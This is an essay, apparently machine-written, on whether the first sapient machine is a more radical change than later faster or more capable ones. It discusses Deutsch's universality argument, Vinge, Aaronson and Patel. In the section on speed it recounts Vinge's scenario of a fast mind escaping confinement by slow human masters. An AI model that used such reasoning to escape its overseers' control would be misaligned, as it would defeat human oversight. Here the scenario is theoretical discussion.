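# Whether the First Sapient Machine Is a More Radical Change Than Later Improvements

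## What counts as sapience, and what counts as a radical change

A sapient machine is one that can reason, understand and explain things in general, as people do. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have argued since the 1960s about what would follow from building one. Some hold that the first sapient machine would be the only radical change, and that faster and more capable machines would only extend it. Others expect equally radical changes later, and a third group doubts that anyone could identify a first sapient machine.

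Suppose an engineer switches on a machine that understands what it reads roughly as well as an ordinary adult does. It can explain why the seasons change, notice where its explanation is weak and fix it. Some years later the engineer runs the same program on hardware a million times faster, and it gets through a forty-year career's worth of thinking in about 21 minutes. One reader will call the original machine the more radical change, because no artefact before it understood anything and the fast machine only does the same thing faster. Another will choose the fast machine, because one more ordinary mind adds little to a world of about eight billion people, whereas a mind that fast might transform a science.

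These two readers use "radical" in different senses and may not disagree about any fact. Distinguishing the senses resolves much of the dispute, but it leaves open whether some later machine could have abilities that no amount of extra speed or memory would have given the original.

### Sapience and its neighbours

The contrast between sapience and sentience owes much to the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars and Robert Brandom, who developed his ideas. In this tradition, a sentient creature can tell one stimulus from another and respond suitably. A sapient creature can also make claims, which get their meaning from their role in reasoning. Brandom's example is a parrot that has learnt to squawk "that's red" at red things. The parrot may pick out red things as reliably as a person does, but a person who calls something red also knows that it must therefore be coloured and not green, can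 give its redness as a reason for stopping the car, and can defend the claim if somebody doubts it. The parrot can do none of this, so on Brandom's account its squawk is not a claim.

Writers on AI usually use "sentience" to mean something closer to feeling. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act as well as talk, uses the word only for experience that is good or bad for the one who has it, such as pleasure, suffering and desire. It separates this from phenomenal consciousness, which a system has if there is "something it is like" to be that system, in Thomas Nagel's phrase, and from access consciousness, Ned Block's term for information being available for reasoning and the control of action. For the question of radical change, it is enough to define sentience more broadly, as the capacity to feel or have experiences. Many animals have this capacity without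 sapience, such as a dog that feels pain from a sore paw but cannot explain why.

The hard case is the opposite one, a machine that proves a theorem, defends each step under questioning, withdraws a step when somebody shows it the error, and feels nothing. *Agentic Large Language Models* allows that functional abilities, including modeling other minds and monitoring one's own thinking, can in principle exist without sentience. On that view the machine may well be sapient, though someone who thinks that real understanding requires experience will deny it. The disagreement matters a great deal for how people ought to treat the machine, but it doesn't change which theorems the machine can prove.

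Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a machine with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Definitions of it tend to be based on performance. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, uses the term for a system that does about as well as the median human on most cognitive tasks. A machine could qualify as sapient or as an AGI without qualifying as both. In *Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge raised the possibility of a human-equivalent mind on weak hardware that would be "literally slow". If it needed a month to compose each sentence, it would fail almost every timed test despite being able to understand. *From AGI to ASI* also describes the hypothesis that systems that learn from human concepts may be unable to form new concepts from raw data, which it calls the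 abstraction barrier. A machine behind that barrier could still match the median worker in most jobs, because most jobs seldom require a new concept. It would count as an AGI but lack the general capacity to explain that sapience requires.

Genewein and colleagues also expect the first AGI to exceed people on many tasks from its first day, since current models already do so in many respects. This complicates the order of the two machines above. The first machine that understands will probably already be very fast and trained on a very wide range of text, so observers may find it hard to tell which of its effects come from understanding and which from speed.

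Superintelligence is a mind that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work. *AI as IA* (2025), a work on using AI to enhance human thinking, quotes a similar definition from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom leaves open whether such a mind would be conscious, and also allows for "domain-specific" superintelligences that far surpass people in one field and are useless outside it. *AI as IA* remarks that writers typically explain superintelligence as more of what humans already have. This explanation leans towards the view that the first sapient machine is the more radical change, because it treats superintelligence as different from human minds in degree rather than in kind.

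For Genewein and colleagues, a superintelligence should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and should finish perhaps ten times sooner. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, do not qualify because each exceeds people in only one domain. A system that performs at expert level in every field but above it in none is harder to classify, because it would still have broader expertise than any human has had. Genewein and colleagues place it somewhere between AGI and superintelligence, without being more specific.

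The authors can afford to leave the line vague because they think of intelligence as a continuum. They take their bearings from the Legg-Hutter score, a theoretical measure that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is a task environment that a computer could in principle generate. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected reward in that environment, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that generates the environment. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) gives simpler environments more weight. The sum over all such environments gives every agent, even one as simple as a thermostat, a single score.

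The gradual view does not follow from this formula alone, because a continuous scale can include a point where something changes abruptly. Temperature is continuous, for example, but water freezes at a particular temperature. If two agents have different scores, we also cannot tell from the scores alone whether the weaker agent could do everything the stronger one does, given more time.

### Senses of "radical"

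That last question is the test for a change of kind, which brings an ability that no amount of the earlier ability would have given. To apply the test, we ask whether the old ability could produce the new one with unlimited time and memory. Someone who can only add whole numbers will never prove that there are infinitely many primes, however fast or long they add. The fast machine is not a change of kind by this test, since the original could do the same work given a million times as long. The original machine looks like a change of kind compared with a pocket calculator, but it is much less obvious whether it still does compared with its immediate predecessor.

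The pace of the change is separate from whether the machine is a new kind of mind. A mind that differed from people in kind would differ just as much if it had taken a century to build. Vinge expected the creation of greater-than-human intelligence to bring a runaway, with human rules thrown away "perhaps in the blink of an eye", and wondered what the world would look like a month or two later, or even a day or two. Replying to critics in 1998, he still thought a very fast transition was likely but hoped for a slow one, which he considered much safer.

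A change can also be radical in its consequences without being a change in kind. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware and more efficient software will cut the computing cost of a fixed AI workload at least fourfold every year, if recent trends hold. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Even with no new abilities, they expect the fall in price alone to bring large-scale automation, which they call "cognitive industrialization" and compare with the industrialisation of manual work. They think some degree of it is likely even if the best models stop improving.

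The slow machine that produces one sentence a month is the opposite case. If it were the first artefact ever to understand anything, it would raise many philosophical questions but have almost no economic effect. So the argument that later machines will matter more because they will transform medicine or put more people out of work may be sound and still have no bearing on whether they are a change in kind.

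Some writers call a change radical if people can no longer understand what is going on. In the 1998 exchange, Vinge made a fairly mild version of this claim, saying that superhuman intelligence would bring progress "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. Something can be unpredictable and still be understandable. A club chess player cannot predict a grandmaster's next move but can often follow the reasons for it afterwards. People might likewise fail to predict anything a superior machine does and still be able to learn from its explanations. The loss of understanding would point to a difference in kind only if people could not follow those explanations, however patient the teacher. The first sapient machine, which thinks as an ordinary person does, is not radical in this sense.

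A fifth sense concerns moral status, meaning how much a being counts in its own right compared with other beings. *Weak transhumanism*, a paper on human enhancement, gives the example of a person who gains the ability to run at 100 miles an hour. The enhancement is intuitively radical, but there seems no reason to think that the runner now has a higher moral status. Allen Buchanan argued in 2009 that it is doubtful whether greater mental powers would raise moral status either. As the philosopher Nicholas Agar explains Buchanan's reasoning in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status* (2012), personhood is a threshold, and anyone with the capacity to reason about what to do, hold others to account and answer to them has crossed it. We regard persons as equals even though they differ widely in how well they reason, so still better reasoning should produce an enhanced person rather than a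 new category above persons. Thomas Douglas, who defended the possibility of a higher status in 2013, distinguishes two sorts of threshold. No improvement past a strong threshold makes any difference to status, whereas much larger improvements past a weak one could, though moderate ones do not. Agar compares the weak sort to the placement test at a language school, where students of somewhat different ability all join the intermediate class and a much better student joins the advanced one. The equality of human persons is consistent with both sorts, since the differences among humans may all be moderate, so it cannot show that Buchanan is right. Buchanan's better point is that nobody has described what the higher threshold would be. Agar replies that we should expect to be unable to describe it, because anyone who really understood the reasoning it requires would already have crossed it.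 This answers the objection but makes the claim that a higher status is possible very hard for a mere person to check.

### Where the dispute comes from

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, by the statistician I. J. Good (1966, though other writers usually date it to 1965), is the standard starting point for the idea of a machine that outthinks everyone. It opens by stating that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, those could design better ones again, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good thought that machines were faster and more accurate at routine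 calculation but that people had more imagination, so an ultraintelligent machine would have to be more than a faster calculator. His definition leaves out a machine that merely equals an ordinary person, and the paper does not consider which of the two would be the greater novelty.

In an essay first given as a talk at a symposium sponsored by a NASA research centre in March 1993, Vinge forecast greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. He called the event a singularity, a point at which old models of the world stop working, and wrote that the coming era would be "as radically different from our human past as we humans are" from the lower animals. Vinge bases this comparison on speed. Animals adapt at the rate of natural selection, humans can solve many problems thousands of times faster by trying things out in their heads, and machines will run such simulations faster still.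 Later in the essay, he distinguishes a mind that only thinks faster from a superhumanity that is more than that, and expects the difference to be profound, though hard to describe. The comparison with animals needs this second idea to support a change of kind, since people do not appear to differ from dogs mainly in how quickly they think.

Five years later, the economist Robin Hanson organized *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* to have the idea examined more closely than it had been in general conversation. He invited 34 people to comment, including Good and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. Thirteen did so, Vinge answered, and an open discussion followed on the Extropians email list from September 6 to 20, 1998. Vinge reported that in earlier conversations people had mostly doubted that machines could ever equal human minds. This group most often criticized the claim that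 superhuman minds would be unknowable. Hanson held that a creature with human-level cognition could understand higher levels at least in a general way, if slowly. Vinge had no decisive argument against this and admitted that he found such a level-headed view more and more plausible, though his intuition was still that it was wrong.

### Three views

The positions in this debate differ on which advances in machine intelligence are changes in kind rather than degree. People who hold any of them can agree that later machines may arrive suddenly or have larger effects on the world than the first sapient one.

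On the threshold view, becoming sapient is the only change of kind, and every later improvement is a change of degree. The physicist David Deutsch, its best-known defender, argues that any mind able to create explanations in general can reach every explanation that can be understood. On this view, sapience is what Douglas calls a strong threshold.

The further-change view is that minds above the human level can differ from us in kind, as we differ from animals. Its supporters accept that some later machines would only be faster versions of a human-equivalent mind, which Vinge calls weak superhumanity, but they deny that all later machines must be like this. On this view, sapience is a weak threshold, and at least one more could lie above it.

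On the gradual view, no single step, including the arrival of sapience, is a sharp change of kind. The abilities that make up understanding may come separately and by degrees, in which case many machines would be partly sapient and none would clearly be the first sapient one. Genewein and colleagues suggest a series of transformative changes rather than one great step at the arrival of AGI, but they are writing about changes in society, and such a series is compatible with all three views.

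## Universality: the argument that later minds differ only in speed and memory

The most developed case for the threshold view comes from the theory of computation. In the 1930s mathematicians found that a machine with a few simple operations and enough memory can solve every problem that any computer can solve. Extra parts make it faster but add no new abilities. Deutsch thinks something similar is true of minds, and that people have already reached the point where new abilities stop.

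### The ceiling on computing power

Suppose a machine reads a row of brackets from left to right and reports whether they balance. The row (()()) balances because every opening bracket is closed later, while (() does not. The simplest machine for the job is a finite automaton, which has a fixed number of internal states. Each bracket moves it from one state to another, and its current state is its only record of what it has read. For rows nested up to three deep, five states are enough. Four represent zero, one, two or three open brackets, and the fifth represents a row that has already gone wrong. This machine can't keep track of four open brackets. The designer can add a state for the fourth, but the machine still won't be able to keep track of five.

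No finite number of states solves the problem for every depth of nesting. Suppose the machine has 100 states, and we give it a row of one opening bracket, then restart it with a row of two, and so on up to 101. There are 101 rows but only 100 states, so at least two rows must leave the machine in the same state. Say they are the rows of 40 and 70 brackets. From then on the machine processes both rows identically, so if 40 closing brackets follow, it must give the same answer for both. But the first row now balances and the second still has 30 brackets open, so one answer is wrong. The same reasoning applies to a machine with a million states, which fails at a greater depth.

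With an unlimited pad of paper, the machine can check brackets nested to any depth by one short rule. It makes a mark for each opening bracket and rubs one out for each closing bracket. The row balances if there is always a mark to rub out when the machine needs one, and none are left at the end. Adding the pad and the rule is a change of kind by the test in the previous section, because adding any finite number of states to the old machine would still have left rows that it got wrong.

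In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described a more general machine of this sort, with a fixed list of instructions and an endless tape that it can read, write on and move along in both directions. He proved that one such machine can imitate any other if the other's instructions are written on its tape, a property called computational universality. A second tape or a thousand processors would speed up the work but would not let the machine solve any new problems. Some problems are beyond any such machine, such as deciding, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop. The claim that Turing's machines can carry out every step-by-step procedure is called the Church-Turing thesis. Nobody can prove it, since "step-by-step procedure" is an informal idea, but the different definitions mathematicians have proposed for it have repeatedly turned out to cover the same problems.

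The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2008), in *The Singularity Is Far*, used this ceiling to argue against the idea that future AIs would be as incomprehensible to us as we are to dogs. He wrote that the same intuition would lead us to expect some model of computation to outclass Turing machines as thoroughly as they outclass finite automata, which we know is wrong. He agreed that a human who thought ten thousand times faster would be impressive, but said people could still understand such beings' history by playing it "in extreme slow motion" (one day of it would take about 27 years). In the comments, he suggested that one sign of greater-than-human intelligence would be proving the unproven Riemann hypothesis in a second or less. He accepted that future beings might run a million times faster than he did, but because of the Church-Turing thesis he had trouble placing them outside his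 own class of observers.

Aaronson's comparison shows that a series of upward steps can end, so the step from dogs to humans does not by itself imply a step above humans. The comparison does not show that minds form such a series, or that the step from dogs to humans was the last. To show that, we would need to know what humans have that dogs lack, and Deutsch has a theory about it.

### The jump to universality

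In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch argues that a small change sometimes enables a system made for a limited purpose to cover everything in its domain. He calls this the jump to universality. *Book Review*, a long summary of the book, describes his example of numerals. The ancient Greek system could not express numbers above a certain limit. Tallies and Roman numerals have no such limit but become very unwieldy, and a million takes a million tally marks. The ten Hindu-Arabic digits, whose value depends on their position, can express any whole number, and a million takes seven digits. Alphabets are another example. A script with one sign per word needs a new sign for each new word, but an alphabet can spell new words with its existing letters.

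Computers made the same jump, often for mundane reasons. In *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, hosted by Joseph Walker, Deutsch said that half a century ago washing machines had custom electronics that could do nothing else. Then general-purpose chips became so cheap that manufacturers found it easier to program one of those. These chips can run any program that fits in their memory, although manufacturers only needed them to run washing machines.

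Deutsch also holds that a universal system must be digital, because it has to correct its errors. If every copy of a message were slightly off and nobody corrected it, the errors would add up until the message was lost. Speech avoids this by using a limited stock of sounds. We can pass on what a friend with a strong accent told us without passing on the accent, because we hear each sound as the nearest one in the stock.

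Each of these systems is universal only within some domain. Positional numerals cover the whole numbers but need extra notation for fractions, and still more for the square root of minus one. An alphabet covers words made from the sounds of its language. The domain for computers has an exact mathematical definition, but Deutsch's domain for minds, every explanation that can be understood, is harder to define precisely. If "understood" means "understood by people", the claim that people can understand everything in the domain is trivial. If it means "understood by any possible mind", the claim is bold, and the further-change view denies it.

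*Book Review* quotes a passage in which Deutsch says that artificial scientists and philosophers will never use concepts that humans are inherently incapable of understanding. He writes that universality implies that "in every important sense, humans and AIs will never be other than ...".

### Deutsch's argument in steps

The shortest version is in an essay by Deutsch, in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), where he replies to the worry that AGIs might think so well that humans would be like insects to them. He gave a fuller version in January 2022 to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *David Deutsch*, dividing it into a half about hardware and a half about software. Together they come to this:

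1. All thinking is a form of computation.
2. The human brain is a universal computer, so it can run any program that any other computer can run, apart from limits of speed and memory.
3. People are universal explainers, meaning that they can create and understand any explanation that can be understood at all.
4. Technology can remove any disadvantage that people have in speed and memory.
5. So no mind can think anything that people cannot.

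The 2019 essay argues directly from the universality of computers to the conclusion that later minds differ only in speed and memory. It does not mention universal explainers, and most of the argument's problems come from omitting that step.

### Thinking as computation

Deutsch bases the claim that thinking is computation on physics. According to the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, a universal computer can simulate any physical process, and a brain is a physical object. In the interview with Patel, he considered the suggestion that love or mathematical insight might depend on a special piece of brain that an AGI or some humans would lack. He argued that such a piece could affect the rest of the brain only through electrical signals and chemicals, so a device that computed which signals to send and which chemicals to adjust would do the same job. A person born without the piece could have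 the device fitted.

In the conversation that Walker hosted, Pinker objected that a perfect simulation might go through all the motions with "no one home". This doubt about sentience is a serious problem for the example of love but much less of one for mathematical insight, since the device would produce the same theorems whether or not it felt anything. The physicist Roger Penrose objects more directly that mathematical understanding depends on physical processes that no computer can simulate. Nobody has found such a process in the brain. If Penrose were right, a program alone could never be sapient, and the first sapient machine would have to be something other than a computer. Many of Deutsch's opponents in this dispute would be as unhappy with that result as he would, since they too expect computers to think.

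### Finite brains

Strictly speaking, no brain is a universal computer, because its memory is finite. It therefore has a finite number of states, like the bracket machine, although that number is astronomically large. The same is true of every laptop. Deutsch's answer, as he put it to Pinker, is that his own computer differs from Turing's universal machine only because it has limited memory and will eventually break down. It behaves in exactly the same way as long as the task doesn't run into those limits.

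This is a good answer for laptops. A laptop that checks brackets by counting needs only more storage, not a new program, when the rows get deeper. Similarly, a person with pencil and paper who knows the counting rule can keep going until the paper runs out, while someone who has only memorized which short rows balance will get stuck on a longer one. So we can keep a useful notion of universality for finite machines: the instructions stay fixed and keep working as the memory grows.

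Paper helps less with ideas that a person has to hold in mind all at once. If grasping a concept means seeing how a thousand parts fit together, a person who can hold only a few of them in mind may never grasp it, however many notes they take. A difference in memory would then amount to a difference in kind. The bracket example gives this objection some support, since unlimited memory is what separates the two kinds of machine there. People can get around the problem by packing many parts into one, as when a mathematician proves a long theorem, names it and from then on uses it as a single step. This has worked remarkably well so far, but nobody has shown that every concept can be packed into pieces small enough for a human brain.

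### Carrying out a program without understanding it

Another difficulty is that a person using paper as extra memory can carry out a computation without understanding it. Someone who has never heard of chess could follow the instructions of a strong chess program, written out as rules for changing ones and zeros. With enough paper, this person could produce moves that beat a grandmaster without ever finding out that it was a game. At one step per second, a billion steps would take about 32 years, while a modern chip completes them in under a second.

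The philosopher John Searle made this sort of case famous in 1980 with his Chinese room, in which a man who knows no Chinese follows rules for writing replies in Chinese. Searle wanted to show that running a program is never enough for understanding. Deutsch's argument has a problem even if Searle was wrong. Many of Searle's critics say that the whole system of man, rules and paper understands Chinese, although the man does not. By the same reasoning, if a machine had a new idea and a person worked through its program by hand, the whole system would understand the idea, but the person would know only that the next step was to change a zero to a one. Computation theory supports Deutsch's claim that human brains "can think anything that AGIs can" only if thinking a thought means carrying out the steps.

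Deutsch's argument works better if the extra hardware is connected to the brain, so that it serves the person's own thinking. Someone with a large enough addition might then really come to understand the machine's idea. But the change could leave them as different from their former self as an adult is from a toddler. A toddler can understand quantum mechanics in the sense that they can become someone who does, but it would be odd to conclude that toddlers and physicists don't differ in any important way in what they understand.

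Deutsch extended the argument to apes, telling Patel that an ape could be programmed with a fully human intellect through intricate changes to its neurons that transferred the program from a human mind. He guessed that this was possible even though apes have far less memory, because people never use all of theirs at once. During the interview, for example, he was not using his ability to play the piano or drive a car. He added that the project would be highly immoral, since it would deliberately create a person in deficient hardware.

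This position is consistent, but it means that universal hardware cannot be what sets people apart from apes, or even from the chip in a washing machine. *Are Human Brains Universal?*, a question on an online discussion forum, says that if human brains are universal in a way that puts them level with a superintelligence, it must be a way in which chimpanzee brains are not, and it admits to having no rigorous definition of that property. If people can already think whatever a machine can, because somebody could give them the right hardware and program, then apes can already think whatever people can, and the threshold that the argument is supposed to defend disappears. So the threshold has to be in the software that people have now and apes don't.

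### From universal computation to universal explanation

The claim that people are universal explainers needs support beyond the universality of computers. A universal computer can run any program it is given, which is a different ability from coming up with explanations that nobody has provided. Deutsch recognizes this difference. He told Pinker that the main thing a universal machine would lack is knowledge, because almost none of what it needs for a task can be built in from the start. In his essay *Creative blocks*, he says that what distinguishes human brains is qualitatively different from every other function of a physical system, and that nobody can specify it the way they specify other programs.

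One reason Deutsch gives is that explaining is a general procedure. People guess at an explanation, criticize it and guess again, and they prefer explanations that are hard to vary, meaning that changing the details would spoil them. Nothing in this method limits it to particular subjects. As *Book Review* summarizes the idea, a cat can never understand some facts because cats, unlike humans, do not explain anything.

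He also argues that the alternative, that some things are beyond human understanding, is a bad explanation. He admitted to Patel that no experiment could refute his own view, which is a philosophical theory. But he argued that if people may say something is beyond human understanding without explaining why, they may say it about anything. They could also claim that a robot reciting a script replaced Patel a minute ago. Mathematicians who have found real limits, such as undecidable propositions, have argued for them step by step.

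Deutsch made a further argument in his conversation with Pinker. Suppose that in 1900 someone had built a machine to find new ways of generating electricity, but designed it to be unable to think about uranium. It would never have invented nuclear power. Nobody in 1900 could have known that uranium mattered, so any restriction on a thinker's ideas will sooner or later keep it from something it needs. Deutsch concludes that a general thinker must have no restrictions on what it can think about.

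That is a good argument against building a machine with blind spots, but it does not show that humans have none. The machine of 1900 might have kept improving steam engines without any sign that it was missing something. If people had a similar gap, they might see no sign of it either. Deutsch's demand for an explanation of any supposed limit is a sensible rule for choosing between theories. But failing to notice an obstacle is weak evidence that it isn't there if people would be bad at noticing that kind of obstacle.

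It is easy to invent a useless procedure that covers every explanation. We could write out all possible texts, starting with the shortest, and any explanation that can be put into words would eventually turn up. But with 26 letters and a space, there are about 10^1431 texts of 1,000 characters, and we would have to recognize the right one. People must be good at explaining because of how they choose and judge their guesses. That ability could work over a very wide range of problems without working for all of them.

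In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, Vinding (2020) reaches a similar but more cautious conclusion without using computation theory. Vinding argues that goldfish do not understand us mainly because they seem incapable of any abstract understanding, and that how well one mind can understand another depends mostly on whether it can think abstractly at all and how much it knows about minds. People can think abstractly and know a fair amount about minds, so they should be able to understand a lot about minds much more capable than their own. This seems right, and it does not require any mind to be universal. But we can know the general nature of a mind without being able to follow its thoughts. For example, a reader can learn from a good popular book how mathematicians think without being able to follow their mathematics.

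### Patel's challenge from human differences

Two weeks before the interview came out, Patel published the essay "Contra David Deutsch on AI". He summarized it as arguing that the universal explainers hypothesis is wrong because it cannot explain why some animals are smart and some humans are stupid. He raised both objections with Deutsch in person.

According to Patel, 21 to 24 per cent of Americans were in the lowest band of a national survey of adult literacy, and could not find the expiry date on a driving licence or add up a bank deposit slip. He asked whether these people could have created the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch replied that some people have brain damage severe enough to stop them, but that if the figure is 24 per cent, the cause is "definitely not hardware". He attributed it to software, meaning what people have learnt and what they want to learn. His friend Brett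 Hall would like to speak Mandarin and never will; nothing in his brain prevents it, but he doesn't want it enough to do the work. Some of Deutsch's relatives had to emigrate and quickly learnt languages they had never wanted to speak. People who cannot read a driving licence may be in a similar position, except that they would have to learn much of a culture as well as a language.

Patel found it mysterious that people would choose to do badly on tests and accept worse-paid jobs, just as they would if they were less able. Deutsch answered that calling the better jobs "cognitively demanding" assumes the conclusion. If a culture required Mandarin for most of its good jobs, Hall would end up in a low-level one, and observers might attribute this to his brain.

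The magazine The Argument reports that the vast majority of American adults are competent readers but that a significant minority are barely literate or functionally illiterate. So the group Patel described exists, though a literacy test measures only what people can do now, not what they could learn. Deutsch's inference from the size of the group is weak, however, because a common limitation can still have a physical cause. Short-sightedness, for example, is very common and comes from how the eye is built.

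Patel's evidence from twins is harder to answer. He said that identical twins who grow up in different adoptive families have IQ scores that correlate at about 0.8, about as closely as one person's scores on two different days. Skull size also correlates with IQ, at about 0.3. Deutsch replied that correlations are everywhere and that twin studies cannot control for everything. He suggested that IQ might depend on how well adults treat a child between three and a half and four and a half, and that adults might respond unknowingly to something in the child's appearance. Identical twins look alike, so they would get similar treatment in different homes. Patel objected that this requires a trait that parents reliably pick up but researchers have never identified. Deutsch said that parents process a huge amount of information about their children and are unaware of most of it.

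Deutsch might be right about some of the effect, but he has to explain more than the twin studies. In their conversation, Pinker listed four methods of studying heritability: comparing identical with fraternal twins, studying twins raised apart, comparing adoptive with biological siblings, and looking for statistical links between traits and the genome. He said that heritability comes out well above zero for almost every measurable psychological trait. He agreed that heritability is a correlation, and that genes may act through a person's looks or the surroundings the person chooses. But a hidden quirk of child-rearing does not explain the results of all four methods well.

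Deutsch did not need to dispute the heritability of IQ. His argument allows people to differ in speed and memory, and he told Patel that software can be partly genetic without being unchangeable. If genes give some people quicker brains or a better start, IQ will be heritable, and everyone could still be a universal explainer. The twin studies are a much bigger problem for Hall. According to the podcast episode *Episode 53*, he thinks universality implies that we are all equally intelligent, in the sense of having an equal capacity to learn. Patel's preferred alternative, which the sequel, *Episode 54*, calls the "Hardware+Scaling" hypothesis, has its own problems, and the episode credits him for admitting this.

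If universality does not imply equal capacity, a person could be a universal explainer and still fail to learn quantum computing in eighty years of trying, because the theory predicts success only for somebody with enough time and memory. No study of ordinary lives could contradict the theory, and it tells us very little about what any particular mind will manage to do.

Patel described a cat that climbs onto a countertop and jumps at a door handle, having never seen another cat do so. This looked to him like a guess followed by a test, and so a limited form of creativity. Deutsch thought an inborn program could produce the same behavior. His example was a wolf chasing a rabbit through a pattern of trees it has never seen before. The wolf's genes contain enough knowledge to get it through, and another wolf would do the same in the same circumstances. He said animals cannot tell a story about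 the chase, which takes the same kind of activity as forming an explanation.

Patel's more general point was that if creativity can be limited, human creativity might be limited too. This doesn't depend on cats, about which Deutsch may well be right. It requires only that a being could explain some things and not others. Deutsch needs a reason why such a being is impossible, and his account of wolves does not provide one.

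### Catching up in speed and memory

Deutsch supported the claim about speed and memory by pointing out that people have used technology to help them think since they invented writing and tallying. If somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking. Patel doubted that anyone could expand human memory and speed so easily, and they did not settle the question.

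Some limits would apply to people and machines alike. Deutsch agrees, for example, that no computer could simulate the whole universe, because it would run out of time and memory. He claims that people can keep level with machines, but even this needs care, since "slower" covers a very wide range. An ordinary computer can compute anything a quantum computer can, but the most direct way of simulating a quantum computer with n basic units involves storing 2^n numbers. For 300 units that is about 2 × 10^90, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. In practice, people can get the answer only by building a quantum computer of their own. Deutsch would accept this, since he thinks people can always adopt the better machine.

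A better method often helps more than raw speed. A salesman who wants the shortest round trip through 60 cities has about 7 × 10^79 possible routes, and no conceivable computer could check them one by one. Good modern software finds the shortest route in seconds because mathematicians discovered how to rule out most routes without checking them individually. If a future machine has a method like this and people don't, faster brains will not close the gap until somebody finds the method or the machine explains it. Whether people could always follow the explanation depends on whether they are universal explainers.

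### What follows for forecasts

Computation theory establishes that a person with enough paper and time could carry out any computation that a machine can. It also shows that the large step from animals to us does not imply another above us. The stronger claim, that people could understand whatever any mind can understand, rests on Deutsch's conjecture about explanation. That conjecture is reasonable and may be true, but it does not follow from anything Turing proved.

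Even if we grant the whole argument, it is about what is possible in principle, while most forecasts are about what will happen by a certain date. Deutsch sometimes moves from one to the other too quickly. In the 2019 essay he calls it a fallacy to worry that AGIs are uniquely dangerous because they could run on ever better hardware, since the same technology will speed up human thought. But engineers could move an AGI to a faster chip in an afternoon, and nobody knows how to do that for a person. If people got their upgrade thirty years after AGIs did, those years could go very badly even though the two were equal in principle throughout.

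Deutsch also forecast in 2011 that super-fast AIs would never search the internet by scanning billions of documents creatively for meaning, because they would not want to do it any more than humans do. This depends on a theory about what AGIs would want, which does not follow from universality. AI systems now search and interpret documents all the time. Deutsch can say that this doesn't count because they are not creative. He said the same about ChatGPT in the conversation with Pinker, who thought it was "pretty creative".

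Aaronson's essay keeps the two questions apart more successfully. In 2008 he wrote that, if forced to guess, he would expect human-level AI to take many more centuries or even millennia, though he allowed for surprises. That guess now looks much too slow, but this doesn't weaken his argument about the ceiling, which never depended on when such machines would arrive.

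## Speed, memory and complexity: what more of each makes possible

Deutsch's argument allows for later machines that are far faster than the first sapient one and have far more memory. Other writers add a third difference, the ability to handle more complexity. A gain in any of these is a change of kind only if it makes possible something the first machine could not have done even with unlimited time. But no mind has unlimited time, so a gain that is not a change of kind may still determine what a mind can do in the time it has.

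### Speed

Vinge introduced weak superhumanity, a human-equivalent mind that simply runs faster, to argue that people could not keep a superintelligence locked up. He asked readers to imagine being prisoners at home, with masters who thought a million times more slowly than they did. He was sure the prisoners would find a way out within a few years of their own time. At a million-fold speed, a year of thought takes about 32 seconds, so three years of planning an escape would take just over a minute and a half by the masters' clock.

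The factor of a million comes from comparing electronics with nerve cells. *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence*, an online essay, describes a hypothetical brain-like circuit that needs about a thousand clock cycles per thought and runs through billions of cycles per second. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of a chapter by Bostrom, says electronic components are ten million times faster than neurons. Neither figure establishes how fast a real machine would think, because a machine might need many more steps per thought than a brain does.

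*On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) quotes Bostrom's description of a mind running at ten thousand times human speed, which could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon and watch a dropped teacup fall for several hours. Several hours is somewhat too long, since a cup takes about 0.45 seconds to fall one metre, which would feel like an hour and a quarter. The thesis would astonish anyone waiting for it, but a person could have written the same one in about five years.

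Vinge thought that too much speculation about superintelligence pictured it as only a faster mind. To show the limits of this model, he imagined speeding up a dog and asked, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" At a million-fold speed, the dog would live its thousand years in just under nine hours, and it would presumably still know only what dogs know. In the email debate of Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), he made the same point about uploads, which are human minds copied into computers. If they only ran faster, he wrote, they "would not become much greater within themselves". Even immortality would leave them within the limits of their original design, though they would look superhuman from outside.

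The dog argument shows that speed cannot supply an ability that is missing altogether, but not that human minds are missing one. People have learned a great deal in the past thousand years. Europeans in the year 1000 had no calculus, no germ theory and no idea what the stars were made of, though their brains were much like ours. This comparison is not quite fair to Vinge, since many millions of people contributed to that progress and each generation started afresh. He doubted that a single mind of fixed capacity could keep making progress, and expected it to resemble a tape loop after a few thousand years. A mind running a million times faster than ours would live through three thousand years in about 26 hours. So a lone weakly superhuman mind might do extraordinary work for about a day and then produce little that was new, unless it could take in new material or work with minds that had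 started differently.

More speed helps a mind solve a problem only if each try has some chance of success, which a person may have where a dog has none. Suppose a mind has a 1 per cent chance of solving a problem on each try, and the tries are independent. After 250 tries, it has a 92 per cent chance of having solved the problem at least once. If the chance per try is exactly zero, more tries make no difference. Vinge's argument therefore depends on whether there are problems that humans have no chance of solving. Running human minds faster could not prove that such problems exist, because the next try might succeed even after a million failures.

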